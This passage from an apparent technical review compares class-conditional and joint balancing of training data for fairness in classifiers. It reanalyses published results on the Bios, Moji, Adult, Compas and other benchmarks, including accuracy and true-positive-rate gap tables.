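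Such a distribution is harder to find in practice because cell counts are not enough. A bank can compute CB or JB weights from a four-cell table before training, whereas Zeng and colleagues' algorithm has to resample the data, train a classifier, measure the remaining gap and adjust the shares, repeating until the gap is small enough.

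## Direct comparisons on text data: occupations and sentiment

CB and JB weights depend only on cell counts, so a table of those counts shows which groups each target gives more weight before any training. Han and colleagues publish one for the Bios biographies in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*. Most of the experiments below use Bios or the Moji tweets, but only Bios can show a difference between CB and JB, because Moji's classes are equal in size and the two targets are therefore the same.

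### The two datasets

The task in Bios is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography. The input omits the biography's first sentence, which names the occupation. The gender labels are binary. The usual split has 257,478 biographies for training, about 40,000 for validation and 99,000 for testing.

Women are the subject of 46% of the training biographies, so the genders are nearly balanced overall, but not within occupations, where women make up 93% of the dietitians and 10% of the rappers. The occupations also differ in size, from 911 rappers to 76,748 professors, a ratio of 84. *KINDER* (2026), which still uses both datasets as benchmarks for a new debiasing method, lists the overall imbalance between groups separately from the imbalance within classes, since the first can be small when the second is large.

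Moji's sentiment labels come from emoji that its builders then deleted from the tweets. Its dialect labels come from the wording of the tweet, so they are only a proxy for the author's ethnicity. The training tweets have a 4:1 dialect skew within each sentiment, but the usual test set of 8,000 tweets has equal numbers of all four combinations of sentiment and dialect, while the Bios test set keeps the natural mix of occupations and genders. This difference affects how much balancing appears to reduce accuracy.

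In most of these experiments, a frozen pretrained encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers train only a small network on top. Balancing can therefore change only how the small network uses those numbers. The encoder is usually BERT for Bios and, for Moji, DeepMoji, which was trained on 1.2 billion tweets.

### Who gains influence in Bios

The table applies the weight formulas to some of the published counts. A weight of one means a biography counts as much as it does in ordinary training.

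| Cell | Biographies | CB weight | JB weight | Share of total weight: original | CB | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 42,130 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 16.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Female professors | 34,618 | 1.11 | 0.13 | 13.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Male nurses | 1,127 | 5.46 | 4.08 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Female nurses | 11,189 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Male surgeons | 7,521 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
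| Female surgeons | 1,308 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Male rappers | 823 | 0.55 | 5.59 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Female rappers | 88 | 5.18 | 52.2 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

A female rapper counts about 5.7 times as much as a male professor under CB and about 479 times as much under JB. CB slightly increases the influence of female professors, but JB removes almost seven eighths of their original influence.

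Within an occupation, the ratio of female to male weights is the same under CB and JB. Each female surgeon has 5.75 times the weight of a male surgeon under both targets, because there are 5.75 times as many male surgeons. JB also multiplies both weights by the average occupation size, 9,196, divided by the size of the occupation. Surgeons' weights barely differ between the targets because their occupation is close to the average size. Nursing is larger, so a male nurse's weight is a quarter lower under JB than under CB. Male rappers outnumber female rappers nine to one, so CB reduces their weight, but JB increases it substantially, giving each male rapper 42 times the weight of a female professor.

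Nine of the 28 occupations are larger than average, and together they account for 77% of the training biographies. JB cuts their share of the weight to 32% and raises that of the other 19 from 23% to 68%. Women's total share is 50% under both targets. Compared with CB, JB therefore gives more weight to rare occupations in this dataset, regardless of the person's gender.

The two usual measures, accuracy and GAP, also weight occupations differently. Accuracy weights each occupation by its size in the test set, so a ten-point drop in recall on professors lowers accuracy by about three points. GAP, the root mean square of the TPR gaps, weights all occupations equally, as JB does, and doesn't change if that drop is the same for men and women. GAP is also noisy. At the same proportions, the test set has about 34 female rappers, and a recall near 70% on 34 people has a standard error of eight points.

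### What down-sampling leaves

The smallest cell in Bios, female rappers, has 88 biographies. Down-sampling to joint balance must cut all 56 cells to that size, leaving 56 × 88 = 4,928 biographies, or 2% of the training set.

The occupation with the most uneven gender split limits the size of the CB set. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians (7.1%) are men, so a balanced set can keep at most 366 dietitians, or 14.3% of them. Every other occupation must shrink by the same factor to preserve the class shares, which leaves about 36,700 biographies. These include about 10,900 professors but only about 65 of the 88 available female rappers.

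Most of this loss comes from the requirement to keep the class shares. Discarding only the surplus gender within each occupation would leave about 192,000 biographies and raise the share of professors from 30% to 36%. *Balancing out Bias* reports a size of 37,000, so Han and colleagues must have kept the class shares fixed.

Reweighting keeps much more information than down-sampling. By survey statisticians' measure of effective sample size, the weighted Bios data are equivalent to about 204,000 equally weighted biographies under CB and 41,000 under JB. If only sample size mattered, reweighted CB should do better than down-sampled CB.

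### The first comparison on Bios

*Balancing out Bias* reports results for seven training schemes on the same small network, averaged over five runs each. Two of the schemes balance only the overall numbers of men and women. The last column shows each model's distance from one that is best at both accuracy and fairness (100 minus the gap), after dividing each measure by its best value in the table.

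| Training scheme | Training examples | Accuracy | TPR gap | Distance to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 | 0.093 |
| Group totals, reweighted | 257,000 | 82.3 | 15.6 | 0.089 |
| JB, reweighted | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 | 0.092 |
| CB, reweighted | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 | 0.107 |
| Group totals, down-sampled | 237,000 | 82.1 | 15.9 | 0.092 |
| JB, down-sampled | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 | 0.200 |
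| CB, down-sampled | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.043 |

Balancing the group totals has almost no effect, as expected, because women already make up 46% of the data. How CB and JB compare depends on the balancing method. With reweighting, JB has about half the gap of CB and is only one point less accurate. With down-sampling, CB is 13 points more accurate and has the smaller gap, probably because JB's 88 examples per cell are too few to learn 28 occupations from.

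The paper's main comparison uses reweighting for JB and down-sampling for CB. JB scores 74.7 and 7.4, while CB scores 79.4 and 9.7. The paper attributes CB's better trade-off to its design for equal opportunity, but that conclusion doesn't follow because the two models differ in both target distribution and balancing method. With reweighting, CB would have come last, behind even the standard model.

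This is harder to see because the paper labels CB as "EO" on this dataset. According to a footnote, a separate CB row is unnecessary because the EO objective "generalizes to BD", but BD is the paper's abbreviation for balancing the group totals. The paper's earlier derivation shows that the footnote should refer to CB instead.

The combined distance can also hide differences between models. Reweighted JB and the standard model score almost the same, 0.092 and 0.093, because reweighted JB has the smallest gap in the table and the standard model has the highest accuracy. An employer concerned about missing female surgeons would be unlikely to consider them equivalent.

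Reweighted CB is the odd result in the table. It loses 6.6 points of accuracy, although its weights are moderate, and removes only 2.1 points of the gap. Tuning may partly explain this. For reweighting on Bios, Han and colleagues chose the model with the smallest gap among those with a validation accuracy above 73.7%, a rule that allows a large loss of accuracy. They list a single set of tuned settings for reweighting, with a learning rate one hundredth of the standard model's. If they tuned those settings for JB, the settings may have suited CB poorly.

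They also combined balancing with two methods that remove gender information from the text representations. The first, iterative null-space projection, repeatedly finds the directions from which a linear classifier can predict gender and projects them out. After projection, the two balanced sets gave similar results. Down-sampled CB reached an accuracy of 73.2 with a gap of 5.9, and reweighted JB reached 73.6 with a gap of 5.6. Projection alone gave 70.5 and 6.7, so balancing still helped. The second method trains the model against several adversaries that try to recover gender. Adding it changed the accuracy and gap of both balanced models by at most 0.6 points.

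### Later results for the same targets

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, repeated the comparison on Bios with reweighting for both targets. They used a frozen BERT encoder and a network with one hidden layer, and averaged five runs. Besides CB and JB, they tried two simpler weightings that also equalise the genders within each occupation. The first gives the rarer gender a weight of one and scales the more common gender down to match, while the second keeps the more common gender at one and scales the rarer gender up.

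Each version was trained in two ways. The first is supervised learning, with the loss weighted as usual. The second uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns by trial and error. The model picks an occupation and receives a reward if it is right or a penalty if it is wrong, and the weight sets the size of both.

| Weighting | Accuracy, supervised | TPR gap, supervised | Accuracy, PPO | TPR gap, PPO |
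|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commoner gender scaled down | 79.3 | 7.9 | 74.6 | 9.9 |
| Rarer gender scaled up | 79.8 | 6.9 | 78.8 | 8.4 |
| CB | 80.1 | 7.1 | 79.2 | 8.5 |
| JB | 72.1 | 6.1 | 45.8 | 10.5 |

In the supervised columns, JB still has the smallest gap, but it is only one point smaller than CB's, and JB's accuracy is eight points lower. In *Balancing out Bias*, switching from CB to JB by the same method narrowed the gap by 6.5 points and lowered accuracy by one point. Most of the disagreement comes from CB, which does far better here on both measures. The encoder output is unlikely to be the cause, because Eshuijs and colleagues used BERT's summary vector for the whole text, while Han and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words, which they had found gave better accuracy and a smaller gap. The later result also fits the effective sample sizes better, so the earlier figure for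 reweighted CB seems to be a product of its training settings.

Scaling down the more common gender makes each occupation's total weight proportional to the number of people in its rarer gender, which gives the same distribution as discarding the surplus. Scaling up the rarer gender makes the total weight proportional to the number in the more common one. The class shares therefore differ between these two methods and CB, but in supervised training all three (the first three rows) score within a point of each other on both measures. Equalising the genders within occupations seems to account for most of the fairness gain. Moderate changes to the class shares matter little, but the very large change under JB lowers accuracy.

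JB failed badly with PPO. Its accuracy was 45.8, with a standard deviation of 6.9 over the five runs, and its gap was the largest of the four. Rewards that differ by a factor of 479 are hard to learn from when the model gets feedback only on its own predictions. Eshuijs and colleagues also calculated the weights as one divided by the cell's share, which makes JB's weights average 56 instead of one and may have made the updates less stable.

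Han, Shen, Li and colleagues retrained the "EO" objective, and hence CB, in their *fairlib* toolkit with a more systematic search over settings. On Bios it reached an accuracy of 83.8 and a fairness score of 90.5 (a gap of 9.5), compared with 82.3 and 85.1 for their standard model. The gap under CB is almost the same as the 9.7 in the earlier paper, but the accuracy is 4.4 points higher. CB had appeared to lower accuracy by 2.9 points relative to the standard model, but here it raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

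The earlier loss of accuracy with CB was therefore avoidable. But there is little reason to expect CB to improve accuracy in general, because it moves the training distribution away from the natural mix in the test set, which would slightly reduce an ideal classifier's accuracy. None of the other seven debiasing methods in the *fairlib* results beat the standard model by more than 0.1 points on Bios, and Eshuijs and colleagues got 80.1 for CB. The *fairlib* results have no matching row for JB, so the retuning can't show whether JB would have recovered accuracy as well. JB probably has less to recover, because it trains the model to ignore that 30% of the test biographies belong to professors.

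Comparisons across papers also depend on how each one computes the gap. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) divide the calculation into two steps, one combining groups within a class and the other combining classes, and list nine versions of the first in use. If a model recognises 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female ones, the gap is 20 points when measured as the difference, 10 as the average deviation from the mean, and 14 as the root of the summed squared deviations. The number of groups matters too. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) divided the people in Bios by both gender and economic status and summed the deviations over the four groups. Their standard model had a gap of 44 points, against 15 for gender alone in *fairlib*, partly because the sum has more terms.

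### When the classes are nearly equal

Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, trained BERT on only the nurses and surgeons from Bios. Female nurses make up 53% of this training set and male surgeons 35%, while male nurses and female surgeons make up less than 6% each. The genders are as skewed within each class as before, but nurses are 59% of the data and surgeons 41%, so moving from CB to JB multiplies the weight of nurses by 0.85 and that of surgeons by 1.21.

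The two targets gave almost the same results. Kuzmin and colleagues use the root of the summed squared deviations, so for two groups their figures have to be multiplied by √2 to match the gaps above. On that scale, the gap fell from 13.6 points for the standard model to 5.9 for the "EO" objective and 4.8 for JB, while accuracy fell from 96.7 to 95.2 and 95.0. The difference between the targets is about as large as the variation between runs. JB's lower accuracy on the full Bios data seems to come from the 28 very unequal classes, since the loss nearly disappears here, with the same biographies but two similar classes.

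In their Moji results, from a version of BERT pretrained on tweets, the effect of balancing on accuracy depended on the test set. On test data with the same 4:1 skew as the training data, balancing with the "EO" objective lowered accuracy from 79.1 to 73.6. On test data with equal cells, it raised accuracy from 71.9 to 74.8. Using dialect to predict sentiment raises a model's accuracy on test data with the same correlation but lowers it on balanced data. *Balancing out Bias* uses the balanced Moji test set and the natural Bios one, which helps explain why balancing raised accuracy on Moji and lowered it on Bios in that paper.

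The standard model's TPR gap was 54 points on the skewed Moji test set and 43 on the balanced one, although the gap should not depend on a test set's cell shares. For each test set, the researchers used a validation set with the same mix to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Selecting models on a skewed validation set favors those that rely on dialect, so the two figures probably come from different models.

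### Going past balance on Moji

Han and colleagues also tested whether equal shares were the best target. On Moji, they varied the share of happy tweets in African American English, and of sad tweets in Standard American English, from 80% down to 20%. The best result came at 40%, a slight skew opposite to the original one. With reweighting, the gap fell from 21.5 at exact balance to 11.3, while accuracy rose from 74.0 to 74.5. With down-sampling, the gap fell from 23.2 to 11.8, and accuracy hardly changed.

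A plausible reason is that balancing doesn't change the features within each cell. If DeepMoji's output already links certain words or spellings to a mood, a network trained on equal cells can still learn that link, and a mild skew the other way can offset it. Han and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they chose 40% as the best value using the test results, which somewhat overstates its benefit. Tuning also matters, since the "EO" objective in *fairlib* reached a gap of 12.2 on Moji without any reversed skew, about as low as the 11.3 here. However, 40% also beat 50% for the ordinary model in later experiments that varied the training distribution step by step.

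The result was different for a model that takes the protected group as an input. Han and colleagues built a gated model, which has a shared encoder and an additional encoder for each group. It passes each text through the shared encoder and the one for the author's group, then joins the two outputs and uses them to classify the text. For this model, a 40% skew produced a bias in the new direction.

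That agrees with the threshold analysis for models that know the group. In the original Moji data, the odds of a happy tweet are 4 to 1 in African American English and 1 to 4 in Standard American English. An ideal classifier that knows the dialect would need 16 times as much evidence of happiness to label a tweet happy in Standard American English as in African American English. Balancing makes the two thresholds equal, and any further skew makes them differ again.

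The gated model also shows how much harm unbalanced data can do when the group is an input.

| Model | Accuracy, Moji | TPR gap, Moji | Accuracy, Bios | TPR gap, Bios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Gated, unbalanced | 64.8 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 19.2 |
| Gated, down-sampled | 72.5 | 16.3 | 79.4 | 9.2 |
| Gated, reweighted | 74.9 | 13.8 | 74.9 | 7.1 |

On Bios, the down-sampled row is CB and the reweighted row is JB, so they again differ in both target distribution and balancing method. On Moji, both rows have the same target. Without balancing, the gate more than doubles the gap on Moji and lowers accuracy by seven points, although the paper's text describes it as raising accuracy on both datasets. With reweighting, the gate reduces the gap on Moji from 21.5 to 13.8 and raises accuracy slightly. The gate adds much less on Bios, half a point under CB and 0.3 under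 JB.

The extra encoders triple the number of trainable parameters, so the improvement on Moji could have come from size alone. Han and colleagues checked this with an even larger plain network. Its gap after balancing was 20.9, close to the small plain network's 21.5, so the dialect information is the more likely cause.

They also reduced the unbalanced gated model's gap without retraining it, by mixing the two group encoders at prediction time in proportions chosen on validation data. On Moji the best mixture gave the wrong dialect's encoder 64% of the weight for one group and 99% for the other. This in effect reversed much of the skew the model had learned, and it lowered the gap to 7.1 at an accuracy of 73.5, better than any balanced model in the paper. On Bios the same method gave a gap of 11.1 at an accuracy of 80.5. It requires knowing each author's group at prediction time, which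 many employers and platforms don't know or may not use. A simpler version mixes the encoders equally for everyone and needs no group label. It lowered the Bios gap to 11.6 but left the Moji gap at 30.2.

### Newer language models

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, trained BERT to detect hate speech in online comments, balancing the training data either by the group mentioned or by the combination of group and class. Neither method helped consistently. Balancing the combinations reduced the TPR gap between comments about women and men from 12.0 to 7.3 points, but the gap between comments about Black and white people rose from 10.0 to 10.6, and a similar measure over three religions rose from 30.9 to 33.1. Accuracy fell by at most about one point. The group is the subject of the comment, and the words that name it are often part of the evidence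 for the class, so a frequent association between a group and hateful language can persist within each combination of group and class. They also evaluated larger models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, but only with different prompts, so those results do not test balanced training.

Recent experiments with large language models on Bios also leave the training distribution unchanged. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 identified 72.4% of occupations correctly on a reduced version of the dataset, with a TPR gap of 28.5 points. The small network on top of BERT did better on both measures, but it was trained on the task. The reduced dataset probably also inflates the gap, because random differences in small cells add to a root mean square instead of canceling out. The best existing prompting or debiasing method in that comparison brought the gap to 25.9 points.

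*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) prompted 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters and compared the occupations they predicted for men and women. It measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions and extends demographic parity to many classes. A classifier that made no mistakes would score about 23% by the training counts above, because men and women in the corpus have different occupations. Qwen2.5-0.5B exaggerated this difference, scoring 28.3%. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 13.3%, but it predicted only 28.7% of the occupations correctly, so its low score is little evidence that it treats qualified people equally.

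These gaps arise without any training on Bios. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) isolates one source by changing only the first name in a biography. For each occupation, the experiment inserted every name into the same 270 biographies, 135 of women and 135 of men. Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. Since the rest of the text was identical, the difference must come from associations the model had before it saw the task. CB and JB could affect these associations only through further training on labelled biographies, and the experiments with frozen encoders suggest that equal cells would remove only part of the gap.

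## Comparisons on tabular data: income, credit and recidivism

The standard fairness benchmarks for income, credit and criminal justice are tabular datasets with two classes. Equalising two classes changes the weights far less than equalising 28 occupations, but it still moves the cut-off between approval and refusal. Whether this improves equal opportunity depends largely on how common the positive class is.

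### The FairBalance experiments

Yu and colleagues tested their FairBalance weights on eight public datasets. The largest are Adult (48,842 people, labelled by income), Bank (45,211 customers, labelled by whether they opened a term deposit) and Default (30,000 credit card clients). Compas contains 7,214 criminal defendants, labelled by whether they reoffended within two years. The others are German (1,000 credit records), Heart (297 patients) and two sets of a few hundred school students. Four datasets have two protected attributes, such as sex and race, and therefore four groups, while the rest have two groups.

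Each dataset was split at random 30 times, with 70% of the rows for training and 30% for testing, and a logistic regression was trained with every treatment. The median of each measure is reported, and treatments are ranked from the best median down. A treatment falls to a lower rank only if it differs significantly from the top treatment in the current rank (Mann–Whitney test, 5% level) and the effect size is at least medium (Cliff's delta above 0.33).

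The TPR gap here is the highest TPR of any group minus the lowest. The odds gap extends the average odds difference to several groups. It is half the difference between the highest and lowest values of any group's TPR + FPR.

FairBalance and JB, which the FairBalance paper calls FairBalanceVariant, both equalise the classes. The paper didn't test CB, and the closest treatment it tested is reweighing, which keeps the class shares. An earlier method, Fair-SMOTE, reaches JB by adding synthetic examples to the smaller cells.

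*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reports that women make up 32% of the Adult dataset, and that 12% of women and 31% of men have high incomes. To show who gains influence, each combination of sex and income has its share of the total weight listed as follows.

| Cell | Original | Reweighing | CB | FairBalance | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 4% | 8% | 12.5% | 16% | 25% |
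| Women, low income | 28% | 24% | 37.5% | 16% | 25% |
| Men, high income | 21% | 17% | 12.5% | 34% | 25% |
| Men, low income | 47% | 51% | 37.5% | 34% | 25% |

Every target distribution increases the weight on high-earning women, but joint balance gives them three times as much weight as reweighing does. Reweighing and conditional balance reduce the weight on high-earning men, while FairBalance and joint balance increase it.

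The table below shows the results on Adult with both sex and race protected. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last two columns use average scores instead of decisions. "Fair-SMOTE, filtered" also discards training examples whose predicted class changes when the protected attribute is switched.

| Adult | Accuracy | AUC | TPR gap | Odds gap | TPR gap, scores | Odds gap, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
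| No treatment | 85% | 0.91 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reweighing | 84% | 0.90 | 17 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| FairBalance | 81% | 0.90 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| JB (weights) | 81% | 0.90 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| JB (Fair-SMOTE) | 81% | 0.89 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Fair-SMOTE, filtered | 81% | 0.89 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Reweighing barely changes the TPR gap, while JB more than halves it. FairBalance does as well as JB without enlarging the smaller groups, so the improvement seems to come from equalising the classes. CB differs from reweighing only in the group sizes, so its gap on Adult would probably be closer to 17 points than 8, though the experiment doesn't test this.

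JB is three points less accurate than reweighing, partly because the test data keep the original class shares, so a cut-off suited to those shares gives higher accuracy. AUC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, hardly changed, and it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

| Compas | Accuracy | AUC | TPR gap | Odds gap | TPR gap, scores | Odds gap, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
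| No treatment | 67% | 0.72 | 23 | 31 | 13 | 15 |
| Reweighing | 67% | 0.72 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| FairBalance | 66% | 0.72 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| JB (weights) | 66% | 0.71 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| JB (Fair-SMOTE) | 65% | 0.70 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair-SMOTE, filtered | 65% | 0.70 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

On Compas, every treatment removes at least half of the gap in true positive rate, and reweighing and joint balance have the same rank. The two classes are already nearly equal in size, so equalising them changes little. Across the 30 splits, the interquartile range is about five points for each treatment, which is larger than most of the differences between treatments.

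The Compas labels are disputed. They depend on arrests, and Lahoti and colleagues describe them as noisy. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of its members are labeled reoffenders when people in another group who behaved the same way are not. A model with equal TPRs on these labels could still treat people differently for the same behavior.

### Where equalising the classes helps

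The eight datasets show a pattern when ordered by their share of positives, who in these experiments are always the people with the favourable outcome.

| Dataset | Positives | TPR gap: none | Reweighing | FairBalance | JB | Accuracy: reweighing | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 12% | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 90% | 83% |
| Adult | 24% | 19 | 17 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 81% |
| Heart | 54% | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 84% | 83% |
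| Compas | 55% | 23 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 67% | 66% |
| Student, maths | 67% | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 91% | 91% |
| German | 70% | 25 | 12 | 21 | 17 | 75% | 70% |
| Default | 78% | 4 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 81% | 68% |
| Student, Portuguese | 85% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 91% | 89% |

Joint balance leaves a smaller gap than reweighing when positives are rare, about the same gap when the classes are nearly equal in size, and a larger gap when positives are common. On the Default dataset, its gap is four times the untreated model's, and its accuracy is 13 points lower.

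The cut-off explains this, as in the earlier Gaussian example, where equalizing the classes narrowed the TPR gap by lowering the evidence needed to predict a rare positive class. On Default, a model trained without balancing approves almost every client who will pay, which leaves little room for a gap. Equalizing the classes raises the evidence needed for approval, and the clients who are wrongly refused come disproportionately from some groups.

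The comparison covers only eight datasets, and results on the small ones are noisy. On German, the interquartile range across splits is 16 points for JB, and each Heart test set has only about 90 patients. Most of the evidence comes from Adult, Bank and Default. The pattern also depends on which outcome counts as positive. A lender that wanted to detect defaulters equally well in each group would compare different rates, and might rank the treatments differently.

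The results are similar for average scores. Reweighing ranks first for the TPR gap in scores on six of the eight datasets, while FairBalance and JB each rank first on four. Reweighing misses first place only on Bank and Adult, where positives are rare. This agrees with the earlier derivation, which showed that training constrains the TPR gap more tightly when p, the weighted share of positives, is large. Reweighing leaves p at 0.78 on Default and 0.24 on Adult, while JB sets it to 0.5 on both. Adult, the most familiar benchmark, is therefore an unusually bad case for reweighing, and probably for CB too.

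JB's TPR gap on Default is two points in average scores but 16 points in decisions. Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance because it ranks first on the odds gap in scores on every dataset. They value that measure more than the TPR gap because it also includes false positives. Someone who specifically wants equal opportunity has a reason to prefer reweighing on German and Default, given the results on those datasets.

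A recent theorem has the same boundary. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, give conditions under which JB reduces the TPR gap of an ideal classifier that doesn't take the group as an input. They split the move to JB into three steps, which equalise the base rates, then the group sizes, then the classes. The last step adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds:

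log[(1 − b) / b]

where b is the base rate that both groups share after the first step, equal to the higher of the two original rates. For b = 0.31, as for men in Adult, the shift is +0.80 and more people receive positive predictions. For b = 0.78 it is −1.27 and fewer do. The theorem requires b to be at most one half. It also requires the disadvantaged group to be over-represented among the positives just below the original cut-off, since these are the people who benefit when the cut-off falls.

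### Synthetic examples and unequal allocations

Fair-SMOTE and JB weights are meant to produce the same training distribution, and their TPR gaps differ by at most two points on all eight datasets. Fair-SMOTE creates its extra examples with SMOTE, which generates new rows for a small class instead of copying existing ones. This took about ten minutes on Default, compared with less than a second for the weights. Yu and colleagues' results give little reason to generate synthetic rows when the classifier is a logistic regression.

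Ma and colleagues found a larger benefit in a simulation. Their training data had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. The table gives means over 200 runs of a logistic regression.

| Training data | TPR gap | Accuracy on equal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 61.9% |
| JB, weights | 23.6 | 73.5% |
| JB, SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6% |
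| Adaptive, weights | 16.7 | 73.1% |
| Adaptive, SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3% |

JB raises accuracy by more than 11 points here but lowered it on Adult. As with the Moji tweets, much of the difference comes from the test set, which contains equal numbers from each cell (5,000).

The adaptive method starts from the original data and changes the amount added to one cell at a time. At each step it keeps the change that most reduces the TPR gap in cross-validation, provided that accuracy stays within one point of the untreated model's. The method could reach JB, which makes all cells equal, but the search ended at other allocations with smaller gaps.

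The same study used Compas with sex as the protected attribute, leaving sex and race out of the inputs. Over 100 random splits, JB reduced the TPR gap whether it used weights, SMOTE or a diffusion model (a neural network that generates new rows from noise). The adaptive allocation reduced the gap further in all three cases, and most of that reduction came from its first change. Ma and colleagues then chose a separate cut-off for each group to limit the remaining gap. After that, JB sometimes predicted worse than the untreated model, while the adaptive versions did better than JB. Equal cells are therefore a convenient starting point, but a bank with enough validation data can search for a better allocation.

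A small gap can also be misleading. In the simulation, as positives in group B became rarer in the training data, the untreated model's gap first grew and then shrank because the model missed more positives in both groups.

### Weights by group and weights by cell

Lahoti and colleagues compared JB with weights that balance only the group totals. They trained a small neural network on Adult, Compas and LSAC, a set of law students labelled by whether they passed the bar exam. The four groups are Black men, Black women, white men and white women, but the network did not take race or sex as input. The figures are AUCs averaged over ten runs.

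| Dataset | Weights | Overall | Mean of groups | Worst group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Adult | Group totals | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Adult | JB | 0.897 | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| LSAC | None | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| LSAC | Group totals | 0.794 | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| LSAC | JB | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
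| Compas | None | 0.748 | 0.730 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| Compas | Group totals | 0.744 | 0.727 | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Compas | JB | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.678 | 0.764 |

On the Adult dataset, joint balance raised the AUC for Black women, the smallest group, by almost six points without changing the overall AUC. Balancing the group totals raised the AUC for Black women by less than one point. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to base rates, which remain unequal under group weights.

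The other two datasets didn't show this benefit. Compared with using no weights, JB made the ranking worse for the smallest group on both LSAC and Compas, and it also lowered the overall AUC on Compas by two points. It still beat the group weights for the smallest group on all three datasets.

These AUC results measure how well the model ranks people within each group. They don't show whether JB brought equal opportunity, because a model can have the same AUC in every group and still have a large TPR gap at a shared cut-off. They do show that JB can do more than shift the cut-off, since that alone would leave AUC unchanged.

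### Boosting with balanced weights

AdaBoost, a common method for tabular data, builds a classifier in rounds. Each round adds a simple rule, here a decision tree with a single question, and then raises the weight of the people the rules so far have misclassified. Any balance in the initial weights can therefore disappear during training.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, restore the balance in every boosting round. Their method, FairProj, changes AdaBoost's current weights as little as needed to bring the total weights of the two groups' positives within ε of each other. CB and JB both make these totals equal, but reweighing generally doesn't. FairProj doesn't constrain the negatives, so it resembles CB applied only to the positive class.

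The table gives accuracy followed by the TPR gap, averaged over ten random splits. The protected attribute is sex for Adult and German and race for Compas. The last row shows exponentiated gradient, which constrains the model's predictions directly.

| Method | Adult | German | Compas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 85.4%, 18.5 | 74.5%, 9.7 | 66.9%, 18.8 |
| Reweighing | 85.3%, 11.5 | 74.9%, 5.7 | 66.2%, 17.9 |
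| FairProj, ε = 0.25 | 81.1%, 4.3 | 73.3%, 4.6 | 66.9%, 18.8 |
| FairProj, ε = 0.10 | 80.4%, 2.9 | 73.5%, 6.3 | 66.0%, 16.9 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 76.1%, 0.0 | 70.0%, 0.0 | 58.6%, 5.0 |

FairProj has a much smaller gap than reweighing on Adult, but it stopped after 10 rounds on average with ε = 0.25 and about five with ε = 0.10, while AdaBoost and reweighing ran for 100. A model with so few rules may find fewer high earners of either sex, which can shrink the gap by itself. Checking this would require an ordinary AdaBoost model stopped after 10 rounds, which the comparison doesn't include.

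The last row is the most extreme case. Its 76.1% accuracy on Adult is what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone, and its 70% on German is what a model would get by calling everyone creditworthy. Both models would have a TPR gap of zero, and the reported results don't vary between splits.

On Compas with ε = 0.25, the constraint was usually already satisfied, and FairProj gave the same results as AdaBoost. Asiaee and Aryan suggest that the groups' sizes and base rates are too similar for this kind of balancing to change much. They also suggest that the features may be more entangled with race than the Adult features are with sex.

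A proven bound on the training error falls with each round as long as the rules' advantage over guessing exceeds a penalty for moving the weights. On the Adult dataset, the average advantage was 0.133 and the average penalty was 0.325, so the guarantee didn't apply. The rules' average advantage was almost as large on the original weights (0.131).

### Demographic parity under reweighing

Kamiran and Calders tested reweighing on the same census data as Adult. They were concerned with records of discriminatory past decisions, whereas Yu and colleagues assume the labels are correct.

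The share of high earners is 19.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. An ordinary decision tree's predictions had a gap of 16.5 points, or 16.7 with sex removed from the inputs. The other columns evidently contain enough information about sex to preserve most of the gap. But on Dutch census data, removing sex cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

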